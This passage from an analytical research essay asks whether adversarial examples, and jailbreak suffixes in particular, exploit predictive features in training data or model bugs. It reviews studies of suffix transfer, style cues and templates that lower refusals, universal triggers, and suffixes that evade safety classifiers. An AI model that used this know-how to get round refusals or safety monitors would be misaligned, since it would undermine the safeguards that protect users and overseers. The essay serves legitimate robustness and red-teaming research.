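Another comment in the discussion described the finding as an example of a broader one. Researchers who study how models cope with changed conditions already believed that models fail because they rely on superficial correlations, patterns that predict the label in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. On this view, an adversarial attack is the worst change of conditions that someone can find, and non-robust features are one kind of superficial correlation. The comment also cited classifiers that learn from only the finest detail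 in photographs, which people can barely see.

Engstrom and colleagues welcomed the example of fine detail, since it also shows models using patterns that mean nothing to people. But they said their conclusion had not been obvious, because most researchers had treated sensitivity to noise as a flaw that better models would not have.

If non-robust features are superficial in this sense, a network that depends on them should do badly once image quality changes. The medical-image study by Mouton and colleagues mostly supports this. In four of its five collections, networks trained on relabelled adversarial images fell to just above chance when the test images were blurred, noisy or compressed. They still did well on the pneumonia images, the only collection where adversarial training did not give the best results on degraded images. So a pattern that a tiny deliberate change can reverse may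 still survive ordinary loss of image quality.

### Are the fragile features parts of visible ones?

The original paper treated robust and non-robust features separately and said little about how they relate. A non-robust feature might respond to a dataset artefact unrelated to the object in the picture. It might also respond to a small visible detail, such as the texture of a dog's nose, which is easy to disturb but predicts "dog" for an obvious reason. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, argued that ordinary networks learn many features of this second, entangled kind.

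They trained networks on relabelled adversarial images and tested them on photographs rebuilt with an adversarially trained network, the method used to make the robustified training set. If the learned features were unrelated artefacts, the networks should have had no basis for classifying these photographs.

With random targets on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the rebuilt images was 21% to 24%, where chance is 10%. With fixed targets, which rule out leakage, it was 11% to 14%. On a nine-class set of larger photographs, the fixed-target networks scored 22% to 24%, where chance would be about 11% if the classes were equally common. Springer and colleagues note that even small margins above chance matter with fixed targets, because the visible content pushes the network toward wrong answers.

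I find this evidence suggestive but not strong. The CIFAR-10 margins are small, and the test assumes that every non-robust feature in the rebuilt photographs is tied to a visible one. Springer's networks might instead have used other non-robust features, which Crawford and colleagues suspect remain in images rebuilt this way.

On the entanglement view, the patterns that different networks share are close to the visible ones. The view therefore predicts that attacks on a slightly robust network will transfer better than attacks on an ordinary one, because the slightly robust network relies more on those patterns. Springer and colleagues found this on both datasets, and the effect was largest when an attack counted as successful only if it produced a particular wrong label. Transfer may therefore depend on patterns closer to what people see than the noisy look of an adversarial change suggests.

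### Do the features help other kinds of learning?

All of these experiments used supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features are still useful to networks that learn without labels. They tried three methods. Contrastive learning trains a network to represent two altered copies of the same image similarly, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches of an image, and diffusion modelling trains it to restore images that noise has corrupted.

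They used a supervised network to build a dataset of robust features and another of non-robust features. They then trained a network on each dataset with each of four methods, and added a simple classifier on top to measure how much the network had learned about the classes. The score is the classifier's accuracy divided by the accuracy the same method achieves on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score across the methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones.

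The reverse experiment gave a similar result. Li and colleagues extracted non-robust features from a network trained with contrastive learning. With these features, another contrastive network reached 60% accuracy, a supervised network reached 19%, and networks trained with the other two methods reached 10% and 14%.

Transfer also depended on the training method. Adversarial images transferred easily between three supervised networks with different designs, but poorly between a supervised and a contrastive network of the same design. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are "paradigm-wise shortcuts", tied to one way of learning and not truly useful. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone plants in training images so that a network learns to associate it with a label.

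The comparison with backdoors goes too far. A backdoor predicts the label only because someone planted it, whereas the features in the fixed-target experiment predict the labels of unaltered photographs. Li and colleagues require that every learning method be able to exploit a useful feature, which the original definition does not. A method trained without labels is less likely to pick up a faint pattern that is useful mainly for predicting them.

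Their results change the explanation of transfer. Ilyas and colleagues had said that separate networks learn similar features because they learn from similar data, but it now seems that the networks also need a similar training objective. Attacks can still partly transfer between objectives. The full contrastive attack left classification accuracy at 70%, but when Li and colleagues removed the parts that have no counterpart in supervised learning, accuracy fell to 33%. An attack aimed directly at classification left less than 1%.

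### Counting features and bugs

Nakkiran showed that both kinds of adversarial image exist, but he constructed his bugs deliberately. Crawford and colleagues asked how often an ordinary attack produces adversarial bugs, which they define as adversarial images that fool the model without adding or removing features of the data.

Their measure relies on the observation that networks of the same design, trained on the same data from different random starts, often end up drawing very similar boundaries between classes. For each network they attacked, they trained four more in the same way and averaged the four networks' outputs. If x is the original image, x′ the altered one and f̃ the average output, the score is

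JS(f̃(x), f̃(x′)) / ρ.

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of class probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The divisor ρ is the average distance between ordinary images of the two classes involved. If an attack makes one network classify a cat as a dog, a score of 1 means that the other networks' class probabilities differ as much between the original and altered images as between a real cat and a real dog. A score near 0 means that their probabilities barely change, and the attack has exploited something peculiar to the first network.

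The table shows the share of successful adversarial images on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10, the loosest of three cut-offs. SAM (sharpness-aware minimization) is a training method that keeps the error low even when the network's weights change slightly.

| Limit on change per pixel | Ordinary training | SAM | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | not reported |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | not reported |
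| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not reported | not reported | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not reported | not reported | 3.5% |

With ordinary training, most of the images that succeed under the smallest limit appear to exploit bugs, while almost none do at 8/255. The pattern was similar on photographs of house numbers. Crawford and colleagues infer that an attack often needs a smaller change to exploit a bug than to manipulate a feature, and that gradient-based attacks switch to manipulating features once the limit allows it. This makes sense because the predictive patterns in the data shape the gradients during training.

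The percentages in the last column can mislead because they count only successful attacks. At 5/255, attacks lowered an adversarially trained network's accuracy by only about 9 points, from 87.8% to 78.8%, so its bugs affect roughly 4% of test images. The same calculation gives 13% or 14% for the ordinary network. Adversarial training therefore reduces both kinds of weakness, although bugs make up a larger share of those that remain.

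I would also treat the figures for the smallest limit, 1/255, with some caution. The share of apparent bugs there drops from 64.3% to 23.1% at the strictest cut-off, 0.01. A tiny change to a real feature might also alter how one network classifies a borderline image while barely affecting the other networks, and the score would count that as a bug.

Further results suggest that the measure tracks a real difference. The networks had trained on randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured images, so the features they learned should survive such changes. Crawford and colleagues applied the same changes to adversarial images. The networks still gave the attacker's label to 95.1% of images from an ordinary attack, but to only 3.9% of images made with Nakkiran's method, which are designed not to transfer. For 85.7% of those non-transferring images, the networks returned to the correct answer.

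The second finding is that SAM removed many of the bugs but left the features as fragile as before. Bugs tend to sit in narrow dips where the network's error changes sharply, and SAM steers training away from such dips. The average change needed to manipulate the features had a Euclidean length of 0.38 with or without SAM, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training.

The SAM results also show that fixing bugs alone gives little protection. At 1/255, the SAM network kept 79.1% accuracy under attack and the ordinary network kept 66.5%. At 3/255 the figures were 7.5% and 3.7%, and by 8/255 both were below 1%. For these networks, the results confirm the original team's 2019 prediction that removing bugs would not eliminate adversarial examples.

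### Transfer and learnability as a test

The claim that survived the replies is that some adversarial images exploit features that help to classify real photographs, while others exploit bugs in a single network. As Nakkiran put it, which kind you get "depends on how you find them".

Two checks can distinguish adversarial images that exploit features from those that exploit bugs. Transfer is whether an altered image also fools separately trained networks. Learnability is whether a new network trained on altered images with the attacker's labels can classify unaltered ones. The checks agree in the clear cases, with images from ordinary attacks doing well on both and Nakkiran's images failing both.

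Transfer is easier to check because it can be tested on a single image, but it is indirect evidence. Networks of the same design might share quirks that predict nothing, and Li and colleagues showed that failure to transfer can reflect a different training method. Learnability is closer to the definition of a useful feature, but it can only be tested on a whole collection of images, and the test needs fixed targets or a similar control to keep robust features from leaking in.

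Many images probably fall between the extremes. Crawford and colleagues expect bugs and feature-based examples to form a continuous spectrum, and they warn that their measure may fail for designs whose training runs differ a lot. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a cause other than features or bugs. The two checks are still a sensible place to start for an attack that nobody has yet explained.

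## What would the claim mean for jailbreak suffixes?

The image experiments specified the correct labels, the changes an attacker could make, and the data under consideration. The features hypothesis has no definite meaning for suffixes until all three are defined for text, and none of the image definitions transfers directly.

### "Answer" and "refuse" as labels

The obvious way to apply the claim to jailbreaks is to label each request y = +1 if the model ought to answer it and y = −1 if it ought to refuse. A feature could then be the number of words in the request, or whether it asks for a table. A feature is useful if it correlates with y across the requests in the data.

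But a language model returns a long text, which someone has to label. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) needed a third category, "unclear", for replies that misunderstood the request or wandered off it. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) compared a judge of harm with a judge of compliance on models fine-tuned on ordinary instructions. The models generally complied more often than they produced harm, because some answers were safe without being refusals. In one small model, harm fell during fine-tuning while compliance rose. A pattern that predicts the absence of a refusal may not predict harmful help, so anyone stating the hypothesis has to specify which one the pattern is supposed to predict.

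Complying is also a chat model's usual response to requests, so a jailbreak only has to stop the model from making an exception and refusing. By contrast, an attack that makes a classifier call a panda a gibbon has to produce an answer that nothing visible in the picture supports. Wei and colleagues make a similar distinction when they write that jailbreaks aim to elicit unsafe capabilities "rather than cause model errors".

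This makes bugs harder to recognise in text. If a suffix disabled refusal by hitting some accidental weakness in the network, the model would fall back on answering, fluently and on topic. A sensible reply is therefore no evidence that the suffix was meaningful.

### What an appended string can change

For suffixes, the set of allowed changes is roughly every string up to some length that an attacker can add after the request. The set has to exclude strings that change what the user is asking for. If a suffix withdrew the request and asked for a soup recipe, the model would give a helpful reply and would be right to do so.

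An image attack can strengthen some patterns in the image and weaken others, but a suffix can only add cues, because it leaves every word of the request in place. If a dangerous word in the request normally triggers a refusal, the suffix has to outweigh that word or interfere with how the model processes it.

Tokens also can't be changed in small steps. In the mathematical model of Ilyas and colleagues, vulnerability came from a mismatch between the attacker's measure of distance and the one implied by the data, but there is no agreed distance between two words to use as the attacker's measure. The nearest equivalent to a small change in an image is an embedding suffix. A network turns each token into a vector before processing it, and researchers can optimize such vectors directly. Unlike the vectors in a token suffix, these don't have to match real vocabulary items. But no training document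 contained an embedding suffix, so the success of embedding suffixes is weaker evidence about patterns in the training text than the success of token suffixes.

### Which data distribution?

Whether a feature is useful depends on the data distribution, and a chat model learns from at least three. Pretraining text mostly has no "answer" or "refuse" labels, but it has related patterns, such as that a text that begins by agreeing to do something usually goes on to do it. In instruction data, nearly every request gets an answer. Refusal data pair harmful requests with refusals, and often include some harmless requests too. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) bases its account of jailbreaks on which kinds of language each part of training covers.

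The choice matters because the same pattern can be useful in one dataset and useless in another. Mixing datasets also creates new patterns. If developers combine instruction data with refusal data, anything that distinguishes the two sources will predict whether the model should answer, even if it has nothing to do with harm. For instance, the refusal examples might be short, blunt questions, while the instruction examples specify how the reply should look.

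### A non-robust feature that anyone can see

In an invented example, a developer trains a model on 1,000 requests, half answered and half refused. Some requests include a format cue, a line describing the layout of the reply.

| | Answered | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the cue | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Without the cue | 140 | 460 | 600 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Score the cue as 1 when it is present and 0 when it is absent. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is √(0.4 × 0.6), or about 0.49. After rescaling to mean 0 and variance 1, as the original definition requires, a request with the cue scores about 1.22 and one without it scores about −0.82. The average score is then 0.65 for answered requests and −0.65 for refused ones, so the cue's usefulness is

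½ × 0.65 − ½ × (−0.65) = 0.65.

Now let an attacker add the cue to every request that the model should refuse. All of those requests score 1.22. The attacker leaves the other half alone, because adding the cue there would only strengthen the correlation. Keeping the original scale, the usefulness becomes

½ × 0.65 − ½ × 1.22 ≈ −0.29.

The cue is now correlated with the wrong answer. If the attacker could also delete it from the answered requests, the figure would be about −1.02. A model that relied only on the cue would have been right on 820 of the original requests but only 360 after the attack.

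Whether a real model answers also depends on what the request asks for. In this data, the odds of an answer are about 30 times higher with the cue than without it. If the cue and the content of the request are independent evidence, adding the cue multiplies the odds of an answer by 30. A borderline request with a 4% chance of an answer would then have about a 55% chance, while a clearly harmful one with a 0.1% chance would reach only about 3%.

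By the original definitions this cue is a useful, non-robust feature, although anyone can read it. With images, researchers set the limit on changes so that "non-robust" and "invisible to people" would roughly coincide. With suffixes they can differ, because a recognisable style is non-robust if an attacker can add it at will. Zhao and colleagues treat the two as the same when they describe robust features as "human-identifiable" and suggest that non-robust features may be those without a recognisable style. A readable cue doesn't show whether an unreadable suffix works in the same way.

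Real training data seem to contain cues of this sort. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) split 2,134 harmful requests from seven benchmarks into a core intent and a style phrase. In "create a list of healthy snacks", for example, the style phrase is "create a list of". Of 36 models, 32 complied more often with the full request than with the core alone. The comparison is imperfect because the core alone may be too short to read as a request. But in the OLMo family, whose tuning data are public, the style phrases that raised compliance were also more common in those data.

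The team's fine-tuning experiments are more convincing. After fine-tuning on harmless requests in one style, a model became much easier to jailbreak with harmful requests in that style, whether the style phrase came at the beginning or the end. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 harmless requests for poems raised the attack success rate on poem-style requests by 39.4 percentage points. Adding safety examples in their original, varied styles limited the rise to 16.6 points. The team also rewrote 50 safety examples as requests for poems, which, in the terms of the invented example, put the cue in the "refused" column. Adding these left the rate 1.5 points below where it started.

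### Three claims behind one slogan

People who say that suffixes are features may mean any of three things.

- The suffix acts on structure that the model uses on ordinary input, such as an internal signal that a request is harmful.
- The suffix exploits a pattern that predicts compliance in the training data.
- Other models can learn that pattern from the suffixes.

The claim about ordinary structure concerns one trained network, and the claim about training data concerns the text it learned from. If a suffix exploits a predictive pattern that the model learned from that text, it acts on structure the model ordinarily uses. But a suffix could act on ordinary structure without exploiting such a pattern, since it might disturb the internal signal for harm in a way that no training text did. The learnability claim is the most demanding of the three and the closest to what the relabelling experiments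 showed for images.

| If the suffix... | Other requests | Other models | A new model trained on the attacks | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| acts on ordinary structure | works where that structure controls refusal | works if they have similar structure | no prediction | changes behaviour that depends on the same structure |
| exploits a predictive pattern in the data | works widely, best on borderline requests | works if they learned from similar data | may learn the pattern | fewer needless refusals, and replies like those the pattern accompanied |
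| contains a learnable pattern | as above | works if they learned the pattern | beats chance on ordinary requests | as above |
| exploits a pure bug | may or may not work | rarely works | learns nothing useful | no effect, or an erratic one |

Universality is the weakest of these tests, because a bug in whatever controls refusal would also affect many requests. Suffixes also differ in how universal they are. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) reports on 1,200 GCG suffixes for a small Gemma model, each optimized for a single request. Most worked on at least 2% of the requests tested, but their strength varied a great deal. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, made 10,000 suffixes for each of four models and found some that failed on the request they were made for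 but succeeded on others. Similarity in meaning between two requests only weakly predicted whether a suffix would transfer from one to the other. So the suffixes seem to act on something more general than the topic of a request. This is consistent with every row of the table except a bug confined to one request.

Transfer is more informative, provided one accounts for how easily the second model can be jailbroken. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes made on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than Qwen's did on Llama 3.2. If a shared pattern alone explained transfer, suffixes should transfer about equally well in both directions. Qwen probably refuses less firmly, which would explain the difference, so a high transfer rate to a weak model is little evidence of a shared pattern. A fairer test would compare the suffix with unrelated text of the same length. One could also retrain a model of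 the same design on the same data from a new random start and try the suffix on it. The suffix should still work if it exploits a pattern in the data, but not if it exploits an accidental flaw, as with Nakkiran's non-transferring images.

Ball and colleagues also found that successful suffixes tend to push the model's activations away from its refusal direction, along which activations are usually stronger when the model refuses. This supports the claim about ordinary structure but doesn't settle the claim about training data.

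### How would one test learnability?

The relabelling experiment is awkward to repeat with text. Suppose a researcher added one suffix to many harmful requests, labelled them all "answer" and trained a new model on them. The model could fit this data perfectly by answering everything. If the training set also included ordinary requests labelled "refuse", the model could learn to answer whenever the suffix appears. That would resemble a backdoor and would teach the model nothing about other requests.

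A closer copy of the fixed-target experiment would need attacks in both directions. The researcher would add strings to harmful requests until the original model answered them and to harmless requests until it refused them, using many different strings across the dataset. The researcher would then train a new classifier to predict "answer" for the altered harmful requests and "refuse" for the altered harmless ones. The visible content would push the classifier toward the wrong rule. If it still did better than chance on ordinary requests with correct labels, the added strings must have carried something that predicts the right label.

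The choice of starting weights is another difficulty. The image networks were trained from random weights, but a language model trained that way on a few thousand requests would learn very little. A pretrained model may already have learned the pattern, so good results could reflect shared pretraining more than anything in the suffixes.

### Starting from the training data

A researcher can also test the claim about training data by first looking in that data for a pattern that predicts answers or refusals, then checking whether adding the pattern changes what the model does.

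Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Mirage*, did this for models that take both images and text. In one widely used safety dataset, one common question word opened more than 80% of the harmless queries that received answers, while another opening word appeared only in unsafe queries. Rewording unsafe queries to begin with the common question word raised the attack success rate on a fine-tuned model from nearly zero to 29% in one attempt. Rewordings without that word remained ineffective. Starting harmless queries with the word found only in unsafe ones often caused needless refusals. A predictive cue should produce effects in both directions, which would be a strange coincidence for a bug. Unlike a suffix, however, the rewordings replaced the opening of the query, so they could remove one cue as well as add another.

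In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied grammatical templates, or recurring sequences of parts of speech. They call a template spuriously predictive in a domain if it is significantly more frequent there than in the whole dataset. Similarly, the cue in the invented example appears in 72% of answered requests and 40% of all requests. They first fine-tuned OLMo 2 models on facts about places, people, organisations and creative works, using a fixed template for each type of fact. The models gave the expected completion at least 90% of the time even when the researchers replaced key words with their opposites, but did much worse when the template came from a different domain. So models learn such patterns when the data contain them.

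The team then took a template from a part of the training data that contained no refusals and combined it with 1,000 harmful requests. OLMo 2 7B refused 40.0% of the unmodified requests. As the claim about training data predicts, it refused fewer with the template's original wording, 2.5% when the wording came in front and 12.9% when it came at the end. But when the team kept the template's grammar and filled it with random words, adding it at the end raised refusals to 54.9%. A template from mathematics exercises, added at the end, raised refusals in all five versions, to between 49.4% and 78.5%. (The paper's summary row marks one of these rises as a fall.) So how often a pattern appears in answered data is a poor guide to its effect as a suffix, at least for grammar alone. The rates also measure only refusals, not whether the model gave harmful help.

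### Does safety training simply cover too little?

Wei and colleagues offered a different explanation in 2023, based on two ways safety training can fail. In one, which they call competing objectives, developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attack sets the first two aims against the third. When the researchers told GPT-4 to open its reply with an agreeing phrase, it gave on-topic responses to 22% of 32 harmful requests, compared with 6% when they used a neutral greeting instead and 3% with no attack.

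The other failure mode is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand kinds of requests it never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues tested this with requests written in a text encoding. GPT-4, the more capable of two models, gave on-topic responses to 34% of them. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for only 3%, and 91% of its replies were unclear, apparently because it couldn't read the requests.

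The competing-objectives and features accounts can both be true of the same attack. Wei and colleagues trace the failure to what developers trained the model to do, while the features account traces it to the patterns the model learned as a result. Those patterns are real regularities in the training data. In pretraining text, agreeable openings lead to helpful continuations, and in instruction data, responses comply with harmless instructions.

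Mismatched generalization is harder to classify because it covers two situations. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes safety training as prone to overfitting to the patterns present during training. If the model learned to refuse partly on the basis of incidental patterns in the refusal data, an attack that avoids or outweighs them exploits features in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues. But an attack might also make the whole input so unlike the refusal data that nothing triggers a refusal, and the model follows its default behavior. In that case, no pattern in the suffix predicts compliance.

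This second situation is an alternative to the claim about training data, and evidence of transfer can't rule it out. If developers of different models left the same gap in their refusal data, an attack would transfer between those models without exploiting a predictive pattern. Testing whether a new model can learn from the suffixes could distinguish the two explanations, since a gap in coverage contains no pattern to learn.

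Another test is to compare optimized suffixes with random strings. If unusual text were enough to suppress refusal, random strings should work about as well. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* found that most GCG suffixes worked better than random ones, at least when the researchers had already started the model's reply for it. This counts against the simplest version of the coverage account, but the account could still hold if only certain kinds of unusual text suppress refusal.

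Wei and colleagues studied mostly handwritten attacks, not optimized suffixes. They tested them on commercial models whose training data they could not inspect, and they call their confirmation indirect. They argue that larger models and more data alone will not fix either failure, and that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the models they protect.

The two accounts imply similar fixes. On the features account, developers should break the correlation between a cue and compliance, and on the coverage account they should extend refusal training to more kinds of text. The 50 poem-style safety examples in the study by Xiao and colleagues did both, so we cannot tell from their success which account is right.

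## What do attacks on text classifiers show?

A text classifier reads a passage and picks one label from a short list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Each training passage has a correct label, so researchers can count which words go with which label and then check whether an attack relies on those words. Of the experiments on text, those on classifiers are the most similar to the experiments on images. The two main studies date from 2018 and 2019 and mostly concern small networks that learned one task from one dataset, which makes their results easier to interpret.

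### Labels that half the input gives away

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether, given the premise, the hypothesis is definitely true (entailment), might be true (neutral) or is definitely false (contradiction). The label describes how the two sentences relate, so a hypothesis has no correct label on its own.

Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in SNLI, a widely used dataset for this task. Each worker saw a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, tested whether the workers' wording alone was enough to predict the labels. They trained a simple classifier on only the words and word pairs in each hypothesis, without the premise. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared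 with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied text, it scored 53.9% on familiar genres and 52.3% on new ones, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

The workers had found quick ways to write what the task asked for. For a sentence that had to be true, they replaced "dog" with "animal" or an exact number with "some". For a sentence that might be true, they added a detail or a purpose that the caption didn't mention. For a false sentence, they often used a negation, or wrote that the people in the photo were sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. Cats turned up in contradictions, probably because so many captions were about dogs. Length was also a clue to the label, since about half of the hypotheses with 12 or more tokens were neutral and about half of those with five or fewer were entailments.

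Gururangan and colleagues call these patterns annotation artifacts. They fit the definition of a useful feature because they correlate with the correct label in the training data and in test data from the same source. Yet they have little to do with inference as people understand it, since a person who sees only the hypothesis has no basis for an answer. The problem lies in the distribution of the examples, not in any single example, and deleting the easy ones doesn't reliably fix it. If every contradiction that contains "no" is removed, the word then predicts the other two classes and becomes a new artifact.

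Models that read both sentences also relied on the artifacts. The best of three correctly labeled 93.4% of the SNLI examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 72.7% of those it got wrong. The wording in the second group tends to point to a wrong label, so the model must have learned something about how the sentences relate. The gap of about 21 points roughly indicates how much the model relied on the artifacts, although the second group may be harder for other reasons too.

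### Why a rare word can do so much damage

Even the most predictive words were not very frequent in these datasets. Their low frequency limits how much a classifier gains from any one of them, but not what an attacker can do with it.

Suppose a dataset has two equally common labels, and some word appears in 1% of the sentences. When it appears, the label is "contradiction" 90% of the time. Scored in the same way as the format cue in the earlier example, the word has a standard deviation of √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 0.0995, and its usefulness is

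0.01 × (0.9 − 0.1) / 0.0995 ≈ 0.08,

where the maximum is 1. Now let an attacker add the word to every sentence with the other label. On the rescaled feature, each of those sentences scores (1 − 0.01) / 0.0995, or about 9.95, and the usefulness becomes

½ × 0.08 − ½ × 9.95 ≈ −4.9.

The drop is so large because the presence of a rare word hardly varies across ordinary text, which makes the word very fragile by Goh's formula for image features. The classifier can still give it a large weight because the word reliably predicts the label when it occurs.

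### Triggers that match the artifacts

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched real models for universal triggers, which are short strings of tokens that push a model toward a chosen output when added to any input. The search used the model's gradients, as GCG later did.

The first attack targeted a classifier of film reviews, and its search excluded words that express sentiment. Adding three words to positive reviews lowered the classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%, and adding three others to negative reviews lowered it from 86.6% to 23.6%.

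The attack on SNLI added one word in front of the hypothesis. For each true label, the table gives accuracy without a trigger and the average accuracy over the five best trigger words. The search for trigger words used only the first two models. The third model has the same design as the second but represents words differently.

| True label | ESIM | Decomposable Attention | Decomposable Attention with ELMo (not used in the search) |
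|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 89.5% → 0.8% | 89.5% → 0.5% | 90.9% → 0.6% |
| Neutral | 84.6% → 3.8% | 79.7% → 16.0% | 83.0% → 19.0% |
| Contradiction | 86.3% → 78.3% | 84.8% → 66.6% | 85.2% → 65.8% |

To find out why this worked, Wallace and colleagues ranked every word in SNLI by its pointwise mutual information with each label,

PMI = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ],

which is high when a word and a label occur together more often than chance would predict. Gururangan and colleagues had used the same measure to find the artifacts. All ten of the listed trigger words that pushed models toward "contradiction" ranked above the 97th percentile for that label. Eight of the ten that pushed toward "neutral" ranked above the 98th.

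They also ran the test in reverse. Without any search, they took three of the words most strongly associated with contradiction in the data and added each to entailment examples. The accuracy of the Decomposable Attention model fell from 89.5% to between 1.5% and 3.8%.

This is the most direct evidence from text for the features reading, because the attack leads to a pattern in the data, which can then be used to find an attack. One weakness is that a negation in front of a true sentence can make it false for a human reader too, so the model may sometimes be right to change its answer. But that can't explain the whole effect, because the most damaging of the three words is the name of a household appliance, not a negation.

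### Where the match breaks down

The triggers rarely pushed a model toward "entailment", and the words chosen to do so matched the data less well. Only five of the ten ranked above the 95th percentile, and the rest ranged from the 22nd to the 85th. Wallace and colleagues suspect that models treat shared words between premise and hypothesis as a sign of entailment. This pattern is real in SNLI, where 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. But a fixed word can't increase the overlap in every pair, so a universal attack can't exploit the pattern, though an attack tailored to each pair might.

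Word counts explain much less in reading comprehension. Models trained on the SQuAD dataset answer a question by selecting a span of a given paragraph. Each trigger was a false answer with a few other words around it, placed in front of the paragraph, and the attack succeeded if the model selected exactly that answer. The table compares the optimized triggers with the false answer alone and with the false answer surrounded by words that often occur near real answers of that type (the best of twenty attempts).

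| Question type | Optimized trigger | False answer alone | Answer with typical neighbouring words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 31.6% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Who | 48.3% | 13.8% | 25.5% |
| When | 44.0% | 28.6% | 29.1% |
| Where | 46.7% | 16.9% | 19.9% |

Typical words helped somewhat with "who" questions and hardly at all with the others. The type of answer a question calls for probably matters more. When each question was cut down to its question word, the triggers succeeded every time on "who", "when" and "where", and 96.0% of the time on "why". The models seem to pick text that fits the type of question. This is useful, since the answer to a "when" question is usually a date, but it is harder to detect by counting words.

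Part of each trigger was specific to the attacked model. Removing any token made the trigger weaker against that model, but a shortened version could work better against another. For "why" questions, shortening the trigger raised its success rate on a second model from 49.7% to 72.9%. The researchers chose the shortened version by testing it on that second model, so the gain is partly due to selection. Still, the result suggests that one trigger can combine a shared pattern with quirks of a single model.

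Wallace and colleagues also attacked GPT-2, an early text generator, in the experiment that most resembles a jailbreak suffix attack. A string of six tokens made the small version produce explicitly racist text in 63 of 100 samples. The string's most obviously relevant word, used alone, did so in only 2 of 100. The same string worked on a larger version of GPT-2 in 58 of 100 samples, which fits the idea that models learn shared patterns but could also be because the two versions are closely related. They call the string nonsensical. Text generation has no labels to count words against, so they could not run the analysis that had explained the SNLI triggers. The features reading is therefore least supported for text generators, the models most like chat models.

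### Instructions or surface patterns?

More recent safety classifiers, which screen text for harmful content, have similar weaknesses. *Shortcut Learning in Safety* (Tasawong, Laosaengpha et al., 2025) found that they often rely on keywords that happen to correlate with the training labels, and that they perform much worse when the mix of keywords changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors*, an abstract on the ICML 2026 website, reports that separately optimized suffixes converge on a small, interpretable set of neurons in four text classifiers.

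Newer models can also understand instructions, so a suffix might work because the model obeys it, a possibility that hardly arose with SNLI. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) compared two explanations for how suffixes affect Jev, a commercial model that reads a document and a question and returns a probability for each possible answer without writing any text. If Jev follows the suffix as an instruction, a warning not to follow instructions in the document should weaken the effect. If Jev responds to a surface pattern, the effect should depend on particular words and the warning should not help.

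They tested one suffix on each of nine datasets. Without a suffix, Jev gave the correct answer "yes" for all 264 test documents. With a suffix added, 122 answers flipped to "no" (114 in an earlier run). Direct commands to give the wrong answer had never flipped any. They then altered the suffixes by replacing or deleting the word that named the wrong answer, shuffling the tokens, or deleting one neutral word that carried no instruction. Each change cut the flip rate to 4% or less.

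Most of these changes would also ruin an instruction, since a command stops making sense when its words are shuffled. The effect of deleting a neutral word is better evidence for a surface pattern. But the flip rates probably overstate how much of the suffixes' effect was lost. Under the original suffixes, Jev's average probability for "no" was between 0.36 and 0.55, depending on the dataset, so a modestly weaker effect could move many answers back to "yes".

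When Liu and colleagues added a warning to the question, telling Jev to treat the document as untrusted and ignore any commands in it, the number of flips rose from 122 to 155. The warning cut flips from 42 to 7 on four datasets but raised them from 80 to 148 out of 150 on the other five. The increase seems to occur because the warning contains words that the suffixes rely on. For three of those five datasets, deleting the neutral word from the suffix stopped it from working on the plain question, but with the warning present the shortened suffixes still flipped 76 of 90 answers.

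Jev also answered each question in a second format, by choosing between named options. On the same five datasets, the suffixes changed none of the 150 answers in this format, although an instruction should have affected both formats. On the other four datasets, they flipped 34 of 114 answers in the second format, compared with 42 in the first, and the warning reduced both figures to single digits. Those four suffixes behaved more like instructions, so the surface-pattern explanation has good support for five of the nine suffixes.

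Liu and colleagues compare this sensitivity to a few words with the shortcuts of older language-processing models. The comparison is only partial, because anyone can count how often a word accompanies a label in SNLI, but Jev is a closed model, and outsiders can't check whether similar wording accompanied "no" in its training data. A pattern that fails when someone shuffles its words or removes one could be a regularity Jev learned from that data or an accident of one network.

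### Refusal is not a label in a dataset

The parallel with SNLI is close for safety classifiers, which are trained on labeled examples, but much looser for a chat model's refusals. Calculating pointwise mutual information requires a label for every example, and because developers shape refusals partly through reinforcement learning, there may be no fixed list of requests marked "refuse". Where a developer publishes its tuning data, researchers can count words in the written refusals, but those cover only part of the training.

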